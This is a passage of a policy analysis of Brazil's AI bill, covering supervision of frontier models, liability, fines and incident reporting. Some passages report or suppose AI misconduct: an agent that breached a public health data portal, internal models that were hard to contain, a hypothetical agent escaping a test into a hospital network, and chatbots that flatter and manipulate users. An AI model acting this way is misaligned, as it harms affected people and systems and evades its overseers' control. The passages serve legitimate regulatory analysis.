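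The EU's version is longer, but its exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate them. Brazil's version has no such limit. A CV-scoring tool therefore can't qualify for an exemption in the EU, however small its part in the decision. CGI.br kept Brazil's exemption unchanged in its proposal to put credit scoring on the high-risk list. If Brazil added the EU's limit, regulators wouldn't have to argue about how much each score influenced a lender or recruiter.

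### Could the SIA put a model on the high-risk list?

Article 15's criteria for new high-risk "applications" include systemic harm, so a regulator worried about a model that finds weaknesses in bank software might want to list the model itself.

Some of the bill's wording suggests that a system can be high-risk apart from any use. Article 15 refers to a list of high-risk "systems", and several of its criteria concern properties of a system, such as how hard it is to explain or audit. Article 25 requires an impact assessment when "the system or its use" is high-risk.

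Still, the SIA can probably add only uses to the high-risk list. Article 14 defines high-risk systems by the purposes people use them for, and article 15 expands that list. If the SIA could add a general-purpose model by name, it could impose the whole high-risk regime on a product that the Senate deliberately placed under separate rules. A developer would have a strong case for challenging such a listing in court.

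The SIA can reduce the effect of that limit by defining a use broadly. It could list "automated discovery of software vulnerabilities" or "sustained emotional conversation with minors". A general chatbot whose maker offers either function would then be hard to keep out of the high-risk tier. The maker could respond by disabling the function or restricting who can use it, which might be what the regulator wanted. A list of uses works less well for the risk that a model will act against its operators' wishes, because nobody chooses that as a use.

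Zanatta and Rielli report pressure during the Senate negotiations to relax the opening words of article 15, possibly with the federal government's support. They considered the power to add new uses to the high-risk list crucial. CGI.br wants the Chamber to delete article 77, the late addition on online content, because it would stop the SIA from adding AI content moderation to the list. If the article stays, a platform could use a general model to remove millions of posts without being classed as high-risk, even though an employer using the same model to sort 60 CVs would be.

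### Who pays for the damage?

If the screening tool unlawfully marks down hundreds of women, an applicant can sue for damages, but the liability rules are spread across several laws. Article 35 leaves harm in consumer relations to the Consumer Protection Code, and article 36 leaves other harm to the Civil Code and special laws. Article 39 preserves liability rules in other specific laws, such as the data protection law, under which companies that mishandle the CVs can be jointly liable. Under article 38, a company that tests a tool in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under special rules, can still face claims from third parties.

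The same defect in a model can therefore lead to different legal claims. A patient harmed by a private clinic's triage tool is usually a consumer, and the Consumer Protection Code generally makes companies liable for defective services without proof of fault. A job applicant is not normally the employer's consumer, so she would probably rely on the Civil Code, which usually requires proof of fault, but not when an activity is inherently risky to others.

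In claims under article 36, courts must consider the system's autonomy, its degree of risk and the kind of companies involved. An employer that lets the tool send automatic rejections is more exposed to strict liability than one whose recruiters read every CV. Article 36 makes risk only one factor, although FIEMG writes that high-risk systems carry a heavier burden of liability.

The 2023 bill was much clearer on this point. It made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable without fault, to the extent of their part in the damage, according to Campos Thomaz's *Memorando Projeto de lei sobre inteligencia artificial no Brasil* (2023). The rights-holder groups' letter to senators, Pro-Música Brasil's *Carta IA Senadores 2024* (2024), went further and asked for strict liability for AI developers, with the developers always bearing the burden of proof. That would have protected the employer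 from paying for a faulty model, but it could also have made the chatbot's maker pay for an employer's decision to use the chatbot in breach of its terms.

The Senate text has a more moderate rule on proof. Under article 37, a judge must reverse the burden of proof when the victim is the weaker party in means or information, or when the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. A job applicant who has seen neither the tool nor the other candidates' scores should qualify on both grounds. The employer would then have to rely mainly on its logs and test results to show, for example, that the tool didn't discriminate or that the scores didn't affect her rejection.

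The lawyer Priscila Ferreira, writing in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), objects that the bill makes developers and operators strictly and jointly liable. Joint liability would let a victim claim the full amount from any of them. She cites warnings from two trade associations, ABIACOM and ABES, that this could make a small retailer that only hires a tool as liable as the company that trained it. The retailer would pay for technical faults it couldn't control, and fear of such claims could discourage small firms from using AI.

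Articles 35 and 36 don't impose the rule she describes. But the worry has some basis in existing law, which would still apply if the bill were rejected. Consumer law can already make several suppliers jointly liable without fault, and the Civil Code makes people who jointly cause a wrong each liable for all of it.

Letting the victim sue the deployer also makes sense. The applicant knows who rejected her, but she can't be expected to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the software firm's instructions or the employer's settings. The employer also chose the tool and benefited from it. If the fault lay in the model, the employer can pay her and then recover the money from the companies that supplied it.

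That answer works only if the employer can recover the money. Suppose a court orders it to pay R$20,000 to each of 50 applicants, R$1 million in total, and its contract with the software firm limits the firm's liability to one year's fees of R$24,000. If the limit is valid, the employer would recover at most 2.4% of the total. Brazilian courts sometimes treat a small business as a consumer when it is clearly the weaker party, which might help it challenge the limit. A claim against a foreign model company could be harder still, because the employer may have no contract with that company.

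The employer would also struggle to prove its claim against the model company. Article 37 reverses the burden of proof for "the victim", which probably doesn't include a company trying to recover what it paid a victim. The employer might therefore have to prove how the model went wrong, which the applicant would not, even though it would have no more access to the model than she had. Deputies could extend article 37 to these claims and stop model companies from using standard contracts to shift the cost of their own faults onto small customers. The applicant would still be able to sue the employer, and the company best able to fix the model would have more reason to do so.

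## Who would supervise frontier models and with what powers

The ANPD would probably supervise companies that make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This depends on how articles 45 to 49 of the bill divide supervision within the SIA, since no single article settles it.

Sectoral authorities lead in their own fields. Under article 48, they write specific rules on AI, inspect companies and punish them, within their existing legal powers. The ANPD issues general rules under article 46, including binding ones on impact assessments and incident reports. Article 47 also makes it the "residual regulator", with full powers over any economic activity without its own regulator. Article 4 rules out a hierarchy among all these authorities, including the ANPD.

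The SIA's two advisory bodies are much weaker. CRIA, a standing council, produces guidelines and gives regulators a place to coordinate. CECIA, a committee of experts and scientists, is charged with guiding and "supervising" AI development, but the bill gives it no access to models and no power to open a case.

The committee text established the SIA, but the text before the Chamber, which Data Privacy Brasil reproduces, only authorises the federal government to do so. This is probably because Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that create executive bodies. A government that disliked the law could therefore delay the SIA, although articles 46 to 49 would still give the ANPD its own powers.

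In *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338* (2025), a legal opinion for Data Privacy Brasil, the law professor Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma defends a network of regulators over one powerful agency. She argues that no single authority could know enough about uses as different as monitoring dams, reading medical tests and managing traffic, and that companies could more easily capture a single agency. Her argument works better for specific uses than for a general model shared by products for all three, because a fault in the model is the same fault in each product.

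### A developer that serves every sector

Suppose a laboratory sells one model to a bank, a hospital and a telecoms company, each with its own regulator. If "economic activity" in article 47 means the customers' activities, the laboratory answers to all three regulators, and the ANPD deals only with customers that have no sectoral regulator, such as advertising agencies. If it means the laboratory's own business of making and selling general models, no sectoral regulator exists and the ANPD is in charge.

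The second reading is better because Article 33 already has the ANPD decide when to waive the duties on general-purpose and generative AI, and approve codes of conduct for general-purpose systems. De Palma lists both the approval of those codes and the residual power among the matters the bill reserves to the ANPD. Sectoral authorities also have only the powers their own laws give them. The central bank can tell banks how to use a chatbot, but it doesn't gain authority over a laboratory just because the laboratory sells one.

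Several duties nevertheless refer only to "the sectoral authority". That authority receives reports of serious incidents under article 42 and of unexpected risks under article 25, and it can ask for a preliminary assessment under article 12. A laboratory with no sectoral authority could claim that it has nobody to report to. A court would probably accept that the ANPD takes the missing regulator's place, because article 47 gives it "full" powers, but deputies could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to that article.

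Senators Marcos Rogério, Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus each proposed an amendment to delete article 47, which would have left such a laboratory without any obvious regulator. Portinho and Mecias de Jesus objected that the article concentrated too much power in the ANPD. Gomes kept it, replying that it filled a gap and did not overlap with the powers of other authorities.

Regulators could still come into conflict over who handles a case. If criminals use a model to empty bank accounts, the central bank and the ANPD might both open cases, or each might leave the matter to the other. De Palma describes both kinds of conflict as familiar in Brazilian government. She also points out that the bill often has the ANPD act "in collaboration" with the rest of the SIA but doesn't define the term. It is unclear, for example, whether the central bank could block a waiver under article 33 by objecting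 or by not replying. De Palma reads collaboration as an optional opinion that doesn't bind the ANPD, and she wants the law to define it.

She would also limit the ANPD's power to issue "general rules", which the bill doesn't define. Without a limit, the ANPD could regulate matters that belong to other authorities. The matters she would leave to the ANPD include safeguards against uses of AI with systemic risk. That would be the clearest statement yet of who handles such risk, but it refers to uses, and a model can have a dangerous ability before anyone uses it.

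Data Privacy Brasil would go further and give the ANPD priority in opening investigations. That would suit general-purpose models, since the first regulator to notice a problem may see only the part that affects its own sector.

### Which powers depend on high-risk status

Even if the ANPD is the right authority, several of its inspection powers cover only high-risk systems. A general-purpose model isn't high-risk merely because it carries systemic risk.

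| Power | Systems it covers | Available for a general model with systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Public database (art. 44) | High-risk | No |
| Audits (art. 49) | High-risk, or with relevant legal effects | Only with such effects |
| Joint investigations (arts. 49 and 51) | High-risk | No |
| Antitrust agency's access to training data (arts. 49 and 52) | High-risk | Not directly |
| Request for the preliminary assessment (art. 12) | All | Yes |
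| Evidence of measures against risk (art. 31) | Commercial generative AI | Yes, if it is generative |
| Orders after a serious incident (art. 42) | All | Yes |
| Preventive measures and sanctions (art. 50) | All | Yes |

The audit power matters most for a frontier model, because a regulator can't judge a model's abilities from a description alone. The ANPD can carry out or order an audit if the system is high-risk or produces "relevant legal effects", which Article 4 defines as negative legal consequences that change, block or end something and affect fundamental rights. An automated decision to end someone's welfare benefit fits this definition, but a model's ability to break into a hospital network doesn't, because a break-in causes harm without changing anyone's legal position.

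The ANPD might rely instead on its "full" power of inspection under article 47. A laboratory would reply that this power can't override the limit that article 49 places on audits. The ANPD would have a strong case for demanding existing documents, such as the test records that article 30 requires, but a weaker one for sending its own experts to test the model. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and request access to it, including its source code.

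The limit on joint investigations is less serious. Articles 49 and 51 allow the ANPD and the sectoral authorities to investigate high-risk systems together, but they don't stop the ANPD from investigating other systems alone. It would have to investigate before imposing a penalty, since article 50 requires an administrative procedure. Awkwardly, the bill expressly provides for joint investigations of a tool that ranks job applicants but not of a model that several sectors depend on.

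CADE, Brazil's antitrust agency, can order developers to open the data they used to train, validate and test high-risk systems. It needs concrete signs of an antitrust violation and can ask only for what the inquiry requires. CADE could argue that this power covers a general model's training data once a customer builds a high-risk product on the model, because that data also went into the product. The model's maker would answer that it developed no high-risk system, and the wording slightly favours the maker.

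Data Privacy Brasil wants CADE, the competition authority, to join the SIA, the bill's AI governance system, and criticises the bill for not explaining how the agency would obtain or share data. Its proposed text would let regulators inspect documents and training data remotely. But the proposal covers only high-risk systems, so it leaves the same gap as the bill for other general-purpose models.

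Two other provisions could help the ANPD bring in outside expertise. Article 49 lets it accredit institutions to receive data for audits and research, and does not mention high risk. Article 34 lets regulators accredit specialist bodies to check whether companies comply with the governance measures the regulators require, which could include the duties on general models. Neither article requires a laboratory to give its model to an accredited body, so the ANPD would still need the laboratory's agreement or another legal basis.

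Article 31 gives the ANPD a more certain power to demand proof of a developer's measures against risk. For example, the ANPD could open a proceeding on a new chatbot and ask for the results of tests on fraud or cyberattacks. It would be judging the developer's own evidence, without a clear right to repeat the tests.

Adding "or with systemic risk" to the provisions on audits and joint investigations would close most of this gap. The change would work only if someone could determine which models carry systemic risk, and the bill sets no threshold for that.

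### Stopping a model before harm occurs

The ANPD's strongest power over a frontier model is to take preventive measures under article 50, before or during a case. It can do this if it has evidence or a well-founded fear that a company may cause harm that is irreparable or hard to repair, and it can back the measures with a fine that grows until the company complies. Article 50 gives this power only to the ANPD and applies to all the systems the law covers.

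If a laboratory announced a Brazilian launch date for a model and outside researchers showed that the model could disable hospital software, the ANPD could order the laboratory to delay the launch or switch off the dangerous function while the agency investigated. It wouldn't have to wait for an attack, because the article covers harm that "may" occur. But it would have to learn of the danger in time, and the bill doesn't require laboratories to announce a launch or submit test results beforehand.

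Preventive measures are in the same article as the sanctions, so they also take effect 18 months after the duties on general models. Until then, the ANPD would have to use its powers under other laws to stop a launch.

Article 50 allows the regulator, after a full procedure, to suspend the development, supply or operation of a system, partly or fully, temporarily or permanently. The regulator can also forbid a company to process particular databases. Milder sanctions include a warning, publication of the violation and exclusion from regulatory sandboxes for up to five years. A company that supplies a system in the excessive-risk tier must receive at least a fine and a suspension of its activities.

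### How large a fine?

The committee text limits fines to R$50 million per infraction, but its next words are ungrammatical. They read roughly "being, in the case of a private company, or of up to 2%" of its group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes. The limits could combine in two ways:

| Group's revenue in Brazil | 2% of revenue | Maximum if R$50 million caps the 2% | Maximum if the higher limit applies |
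|---|---|---|---|
| R$600 million | R$12 million | R$12 million | R$50 million |
| R$2.5 billion | R$50 million | R$50 million | R$50 million |
| R$10 billion | R$200 million | R$50 million | R$200 million |

The two readings lead to the same result only when a company's revenue is R$2.5 billion, because 2% of that is R$50 million. The second reading is harsher on all other companies, whether smaller or larger.

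The word "or" supports the higher limit, but the rest of the text supports a cap. It limits the fine "in total" to R$50 million, and the paragraph on preventive measures refers back to a single "total limit". Brazil's data protection law uses almost the same formula and clearly caps the 2% at R$50 million. Courts also tend to read penalties narrowly, so the cap is the safer assumption, but deputies should clarify the wording.

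If a foreign laboratory had revenue of R$600 million in Brazil and R$100 billion worldwide, Brazil could fine it up to R$12 million for an infraction under the capped reading. The EU's limit for makers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which comes to R$3 billion for this laboratory, or 250 times as much.

The size of the fine could depend on how the ANPD counts infractions. If the laboratory ignored all seven requirements of article 30, the ANPD might count seven infractions and fine it up to R$84 million. The laboratory would argue that releasing one model without the paperwork was one infraction. Article 50 leaves the method for calculating fines to an ANPD regulation, issued after public consultation and an impact analysis, so that regulation should also explain how to count infractions.

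For a company of this size, suspension is a greater threat than a fine. The laboratory earns about R$1.6 million a day in Brazil, so a suspension that halted sales for a little over a week would cost it as much as the R$12 million fine. A suspension would also hurt the hospitals and software firms that depend on the model. The ANPD might therefore hesitate to suspend a whole model, and would do better to suspend one function or stop new sales.

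De Palma doubts that fines deter much in Brazil because, she writes, regulators have a very low chance of detecting violations and collect a tiny share of the fines they impose. Federal agencies increasingly negotiate agreements in which a company corrects its conduct or makes investments instead of paying a fine. Article 49 lets the ANPD sign such agreements jointly with sectoral authorities. De Palma also describes a proposal by Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum in which the company writes a plan for finding and monitoring risks and the regulator approves it. Such an agreement could give the ANPD things the bill doesn't, such as early access to new models, but only if the laboratory consented.

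A single act can also lead to penalties under several laws. Article 50 preserves sanctions under consumer and data protection law, though the regulator must take into account any final penalty for the same act. In *Emenda Nº*, Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed that only sectoral authorities in the SIA should apply the bill's sanctions, and only to conduct that no other law punishes, but Gomes rejected this. The proposal addressed a fair concern, that companies could be penalized twice for the same act. But because a general model has no sectoral authority, it might also have left nobody able to punish the model's maker.

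### Who would report a breach like Australia's?

A 2026 incident in Australia is a good test of the reporting rules. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that in June an OpenAI agent, a model acting with some independence, breached a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

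If the same thing happened to a portal of the SUS, Brazil's public health system, after the bill had taken full effect, OpenAI would have to report it as the developer, and so would a customer running the software agent. Article 42 requires "AI agents", which here means companies and people in the supply chain, to report serious security incidents. The health ministry would have no duty under that article if it had neither made nor used the system. Data protection law would require the ministry to report a personal data breach that posed a relevant risk, normally within three working days of learning that the breach affected personal data. But the ministry would first have to notice the breach, and it might not know that an AI system caused it.

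The report would go to the sectoral authority. Anvisa regulates medicines and medical devices, and another agency regulates private health plans, but neither supervises AI laboratories or the ministry's computers. The ANPD, as the residual regulator, is therefore the best candidate to receive it. OpenAI would be wise to tell the ministry as well, though article 42 doesn't require it to.

The bill leaves the reporting deadline to the sectoral authority, and the duty to report doesn't begin until a deadline is set. De Palma places this decision among the powers reserved to sectoral authorities, while the ANPD can issue binding rules on reporting procedures. As the residual regulator of general models, the ANPD could probably set a deadline for them. Until it did, a three-month failure to report like the one in Australia would not violate article 42.

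The breach also might not count as serious. Article 42 mentions danger to life, interruptions of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. If the agent saw only a few records, OpenAI could argue that none of these had happened. But the most worrying part of such an incident may be the unauthorised access itself. A regulator would want to know about it even if the damage was small, because the same behaviour could do far more harm elsewhere.

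Article 25 could cover the incident better because it requires companies to report unexpected risks to people's rights "immediately", even if no serious harm has occurred and no regulator has set a deadline. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report soon after it discovered the breach.

A company could object that the rule covers only high-risk systems, because it sits in an article on impact assessments, which only those systems need. The wording supports a broader duty, since it refers to "AI agents" in general, while neighbouring paragraphs specify high-risk systems. But the objection is reasonable, because courts normally read a paragraph in light of its article's subject. Deputies could avoid the dispute by moving the rule to article 42, where it would clearly cover every system.

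Once the authority has the report, article 42 lets it order the company to reverse or reduce the effects. For a misbehaving agent, that could mean withdrawing its access to outside websites or restoring an earlier version of the model. The authority would still rely on the company's account of what the agent did, unless the authority could show that the system was high-risk and order an audit.

### Can the law reach a foreign laboratory?

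Article 1 sets rules for AI "in Brazil", but the bill has no clause on when it applies to a company abroad. Brazil's data protection law, by contrast, covers the processing of personal data anywhere in the world if the aim is to offer goods or services to people in Brazil, or if the company collected the data there.

Most commercial models should fall under the bill. A laboratory that sells subscriptions or API access in Brazil puts its model on the Brazilian market, even if the model runs on a server in Texas. An open model on a foreign website is a harder case, because Brazilians can download it but the developer may have done nothing to offer it to them. An agent that a foreign customer runs from abroad could also attack a Brazilian system without anyone having offered the agent in Brazil. Deputies could cover these cases by borrowing the data protection law's clause on territorial scope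 and adding systems whose effects occur in Brazil.

Collecting a fine is easier when the developer has a subsidiary, bank accounts or large customers in Brazil. The bill doesn't require foreign developers to appoint a representative in the country, whereas the EU requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint one in the EU. If a developer has no representative in Brazil, the ANPD might have to send its orders through foreign courts or diplomatic channels.

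Brazil's courts can enforce a suspension by ordering internet providers to block a service. The Supreme Court did this in August 2024 to the social network X, which had failed to name a legal representative, and the block lasted until October. A similar order could cut off a chatbot's website, but it wouldn't stop people from using a model they had already downloaded. It could also interrupt services that Brazilian firms had built on the developer's API.

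### Models that never go on sale

The most capable models may fall outside the law because their makers keep them for internal use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

Article 1 exempts research and testing before release, but testing in real conditions must comply with the law. If a laboratory gave an unreleased agent access to the live internet and it broke into a Brazilian hospital's network, the ANPD could argue that this was a test in real conditions. The laboratory could reply that it had planned a closed test and the agent had escaped. The bill doesn't define real conditions, but an agent that reached a real hospital's network was plainly operating outside the laboratory, even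 if the laboratory hadn't planned it.

Long-term internal use is different from testing. A laboratory that spends a year using its best model to write software and design the next model is using the system for its own benefit, which makes it a deployer. But it counts as a developer only if it intends to market the system or use it in a service it provides. It could argue that it is not a developer because the model merely helps its staff, like other office software. Even if the ANPD defeated that argument, articles 30 and 31 would not apply, since their duties arise before a commercial release. The laboratory would owe at most the preliminary assessment under article 29.

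If a laboratory's staff, computers and model are all in California, Brazil also has little basis for saying that the AI is developed or used in Brazil. A Brazilian rule on internal models would therefore mainly affect laboratories with operations in the country. For other laboratories, the ANPD would have to rely on information from foreign regulators, and article 49 directs it to promote cooperation with them.

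Employees could also warn the ANPD. Article 46 requires it to accept anonymous complaints and protect complainants' identities. De Palma proposes adding a programme for whistleblowers who supply detailed evidence, such as a developer's employee who sees the company ignoring legal precautions. She also suggests leniency agreements for people who took part in a violation and come forward. These ideas suit frontier laboratories, where only a few insiders may know what an unreleased model can do. A warning wouldn't allow the ANPD to stop a company from using an exempt model internally, but the ANPD would know what to ask about if the company later planned a release.

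### What the ANPD can already do

The exemption for research doesn't suspend data protection law, which already lets the ANPD act on how companies train models. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using the personal data of people in Brazil to train generative AI. Meta had changed its privacy policy the week before to allow this. The ANPD objected that the company had given users too little information, made it too hard to refuse and not protected children's data adequately. It set a fine of R$50,000 for each day Meta failed to comply.

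The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, make objecting easier, and exclude the data of people under 18. The case shows that the ANPD can act within days and make a very large company change its plans. The fine can't have been much of a threat, since it would have taken 1,000 days to reach R$50 million.

Data Privacy Brasil says that several companies, including Meta, X and LinkedIn, have begun using people's data for training by default and defend this as a "legitimate interest", one of the grounds that data protection law accepts. It considers the ANPD's action insufficient against this practice. It wants the AI bill to include a right to object to the use of one's personal data for training, whatever the system's level of risk. This right would help people who object before training begins but do little for those who object afterwards.

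The ANPD has also dealt with what models produce. In January 2026 it joined federal prosecutors and the national consumer secretariat in recommending that X stop Grok from generating sexualised images of real people without their consent. Data protection law was useful because a picture of an identifiable person is personal data. It would be much less useful against a model that had learned from lawful data how to attack a power grid, because such an attack need not involve personal data.

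In September 2025 the federal government turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency through a provisional measure, which also created 200 specialist posts. Those specialists also have to enforce data protection law, and the AI bill would make them responsible for overseeing AI in every economic activity without its own regulator. De Palma warns that this could exceed the ANPD's capacity and leave activities regulated on paper but not in practice. She suggests that the ANPD help create or train other regulators. That would free its staff to supervise general-purpose models, a task it can't easily pass to another regulator.

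Article 74 of the committee text requires the government to give the ANPD the resources it needs within two years, but the duties on general-purpose and generative AI would begin long before then. Unless those resources came early, the ANPD would have to write rules on waivers, review codes of conduct and examine frontier models with whatever staff it could spare from its existing work.

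## The bill in the Chamber of Deputies, 2025 to 2026

As of early December 2026, almost two years after the Senate passed the bill, there was no known Chamber vote, rapporteur's report or Chamber draft. The deputies are therefore still considering the Senate's wording of articles 29 to 33, under which systemic risk triggers the longest list of duties. Since 2025, they have heard proposals to lighten those duties and a few to make them stricter.

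Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, created a special committee for the bill in May 2025, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur (Congresso em Foco, 2025). The committee's *Plano de Trabalho* (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023, 2025) scheduled hearings from June to September, followed by a report and a committee vote. Canziani told Congresso em Foco that she would not let the bill become a shortcut to regulating digital platforms. The committee is therefore unlikely to strengthen article 31's duty to protect information integrity, even though that duty applies to developers of generative AI and not to social networks.

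Companies made up 33.1% of speakers at the hearings, the largest share, followed by government (27.7%), civil society (21.6%) and academics (15%), according to *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça, 2025). The civil-society figure includes Pró-Música Brasil, which represents record companies, so 33.1% somewhat understates the share of speakers representing business. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and IBM each sent a representative. Two hearings covered generative AI, both together with copyright, and no hearing focused mainly on the risks of general-purpose models. At one of those two, guests had up to ten minutes each, according to the Câmara dos Deputados transcript, which left little time to discuss the wording of particular articles.

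### IBM's case against articles 29 to 33

*Informação Técnica*, by the Chamber's legislative consultants Carneiro and Fernandes, summarises a hearing of 16 September 2025 at which Jonathan Goudinho, from IBM's government relations team in Brazil, called articles 29 to 33 disproportionate. He complained that they cover open and free models regardless of context, the developer's size or whether the purpose is business, teaching or research, and that they could discourage people from making such models. He acknowledged that the bill provides for lighter regimes for open models and start-ups, but found these provisions vague and too dependent on later regulation.

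He overstated the point about purpose. Articles 30 and 31 apply only to commercial releases, so a university that shares a model for teaching would usually have to do only the preliminary assessment. His complaint about the lighter regimes is harder to answer, because a small developer might still be waiting for its exemption when the duties took effect.

Goudinho also feared that article 25 could make the developer of a language model offered through an API responsible for an impact assessment that depends on how each customer uses the model. One customer might use it in a shop and another for medical diagnosis. Goudinho wanted deployers to do the assessment, with developers equipping them for it.

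This is a sensible division of work, but it is hard to reconcile with his first complaint. A hospital can't assess a diagnostic tool properly without the model's test results, known limits and instructions, which articles 30 and 32 would require the developer to produce and share. Deputies could address his concern by keeping those duties and adding to article 25 that supplying a model does not by itself make a company responsible for its customers' assessments.

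IBM also asked for a safe harbour, under which regulators would presume that a company complies if it follows international technical standards and good practice. Article 30 already lets developers show compliance through codes, so the change would matter mainly for standards written outside Brazil. Its effect would depend heavily on which standards counted. The EU's Code of Practice requires adversarial tests and limits on risk, whereas a company could meet a standard for orderly management and still release a dangerous model.

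### Engines and cars

Speakers at the hearings disagreed about whether the law should regulate foundation models or the systems that companies build on them. One proposal, which Rodrigues and colleagues list among the new ideas raised there, compared the model to an engine and the finished system to a car, each with its own rules.

Under that approach, the laboratory that trained a model would be responsible for its training data and general abilities. The Recife start-up that sells an assistant based on the model would be responsible for its instructions, filters and customers, and would no longer have to account for training data it has never seen.

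The engine analogy works less well for models that people use directly. An engine has to be put in a car before anyone can drive it, but anyone with a suitable computer can download an open model and ask it questions. The law would also have to cover a laboratory that makes both the model and the chatbot it sells.

Separate rules would need clearer definitions than the Senate's. At the September hearing, Dora Kaufman, who studies the social effects of AI, asked deputies to distinguish more clearly between "model", "system" and "solution", and between general and generative AI. She and Virgílio Almeida, an emeritus professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, objected to the bill's use of "AI agents" for companies and people in the supply chain, since the industry uses the term for software that acts with some independence. The double meaning is most confusing in article 42, which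 requires "AI agents" in the bill's sense to report incidents that software agents may have caused.

Almeida thought the bill should concentrate on uses because they determine the danger. The same face-recognition algorithm, he argued, can serve a public office or pick out military targets. But he also wanted researchers to have access to samples of the training data of language models used in Brazil, perhaps through CECIA, the bill's committee of experts, so that they could discover new risks. This would mean overseeing the model itself, before anyone had decided how to use it. Samples could show how much Brazilian Portuguese or personal data a model had learned from, but researchers would need to test the model to learn much about whether it could break into a bank's computer systems.

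Kaufman also wanted ministries, rather than the ANPD, to regulate fields that have no regulator. Like de Palma, she doubted that a central agency could know enough about all of them. Her proposal would need to name one ministry to supervise the makers of general models, because the makers have customers in most of those fields.

### Compulsory testing before release

One of the stricter proposals came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and which article 30 would probably bind. In September 2025 Ribeiro, Canziani and other members of the committee visited California with a delegation from a free-market caucus in Congress. Consbras São Francisco's *Comissão especial sobre IA* (2025), a cable from Brazil's consulate in San Francisco, describes the visit. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic advised the deputies to concentrate on gaps that no existing agency supervises. The company also stressed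 the importance of guardrails for frontier models and of compulsory red teaming, or adversarial testing, before commercial release.

Article 30 of the Senate text requires developers only to document their tests, not to carry out red teaming. A duty to carry out red teaming would not by itself stop a release, because a laboratory could run the test, learn that its model helps with chemical weapons, and sell it anyway. Deputies would also have to add a rule about what happens after a bad result.

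Anthropic already tests its models this way, so it has little to lose from a law that makes its competitors do the same. Its support is therefore weak evidence of how much the law would burden others, though that is no reason to reject the idea. In the cable, the consul-general, Ronaldo Costa Filho, noted that OpenAI's internal policies were much the same. He thought that writing such requirements into Brazilian law, along with a duty to notify public-security bodies, would not keep either company out of Brazil or harm Brazilian start-ups that build on models that already meet the standard.

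His reasoning doesn't cover Brazilian companies that train their own models. Beck, in *Soberania Tecnológica e o Futuro da IA no Brasil*, told the committee that his company, WideLabs, had developed Amazônia IA, a family of language and vision models trained in Brazil. Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, said at the September hearing that it was also building a language model. Neither could rely on tests that a foreign laboratory had paid for, and few small companies employ people who can judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a pathogen. Limiting compulsory red teaming to models with systemic risk would probably exempt most Brazilian developers, provided the law clearly identified those models.

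OpenAI (2025) called for a "balanced" framework in a statement of 5 November but did not name any article of the bill. Apple told the delegation that it did not intend to develop foundation models, and it raised no objection to the bill.

### A compulsory first assessment

Renan Gaya of the Ministry of Management told the September hearing that the preliminary assessment, which article 12 makes optional for most AI, should be compulsory for every company. The competent authority would publish a simplified method within two years. Data Privacy Brasil also proposes making the assessment compulsory. It argues that companies need it to find out whether they must do a full impact assessment, and that thinking about expected uses early can protect them if someone later abuses the product.

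Article 29 already requires developers of general-purpose and generative AI to make this assessment, so the change would matter more to their customers. For example, an employer who wanted to rank CVs with an ordinary chatbot would first have to check the high-risk list, which includes recruitment.

Gaya's two-year timetable doesn't suit the developers, however. It roughly matches the date when most of the law would take effect, but article 29 would apply after 180 days. A model company might use its own method for 18 months and then have to start again with the official one. Gaya's wording also ties the assessment to the criteria in the risk classification chapter, which has none for systemic risk. An official method could supply them, and would do so sooner if deputies required the part on general models within the first 180 days.

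He also wanted to extend to private companies the rule that public bodies must stop using a high-risk system when they can't adequately reduce its risks. A private clinic, for example, would have to stop using a triage tool if it couldn't make the tool safe enough. The rule would not apply to the general-purpose model inside the tool, so the model's developer could keep selling it for other purposes.

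### A right not to be manipulated

Data Privacy Brasil's proposals fill seven chapters, none of them devoted to general-purpose AI, but one proposal would directly affect chatbots. It would add to article 5 a right not to be abusively manipulated by AI in ways that damage a person's autonomy.

The organisation gives three reasons. Chatbots tend to flatter their users and confirm what they already think. They imitate human company, which may be especially harmful to children and adolescents. Heavy use may push some people towards paranoia or a distorted sense of reality, particularly those with certain mental health conditions. Data Privacy Brasil expects the new right to require developers to make chatbots seem less human.

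Article 5 covers AI at every level of risk, so the right would protect someone talking to a companion app that is not on any list. Article 13's ban on manipulation depends largely on the system's purpose, but a company could violate the right without meaning to manipulate anyone.

The effect on article 31 could be as important. If the law recognised freedom from manipulation as a fundamental right, developers would find it hard to exclude flattery and emotional dependence from the risks they must reduce before release. The proposal's weak point is that it sets no test for what counts as "abusive". A chatbot that begs a lonely teenager not to log off probably qualifies, but one that is merely warm and agreeable might not.

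### Copyright and article 30

The copyright dispute could change what article 30 requires even if nobody amends the article, because item IV ties lawful training data to the bill's own copyright rules.

Rodrigues and colleagues describe the use of copyrighted works in AI training as one of the most heated debates of the hearings. Publishers and cultural groups wanted payment for this use. Most technology companies replied that they could not obtain licences in advance for so many works, and proposed that copyright holders opt out electronically, for example through robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated programs should not access. They preferred to discuss payment for the commercial use of model outputs. Kaufman warned that the Senate's copyright articles could end generative AI in Brazil.

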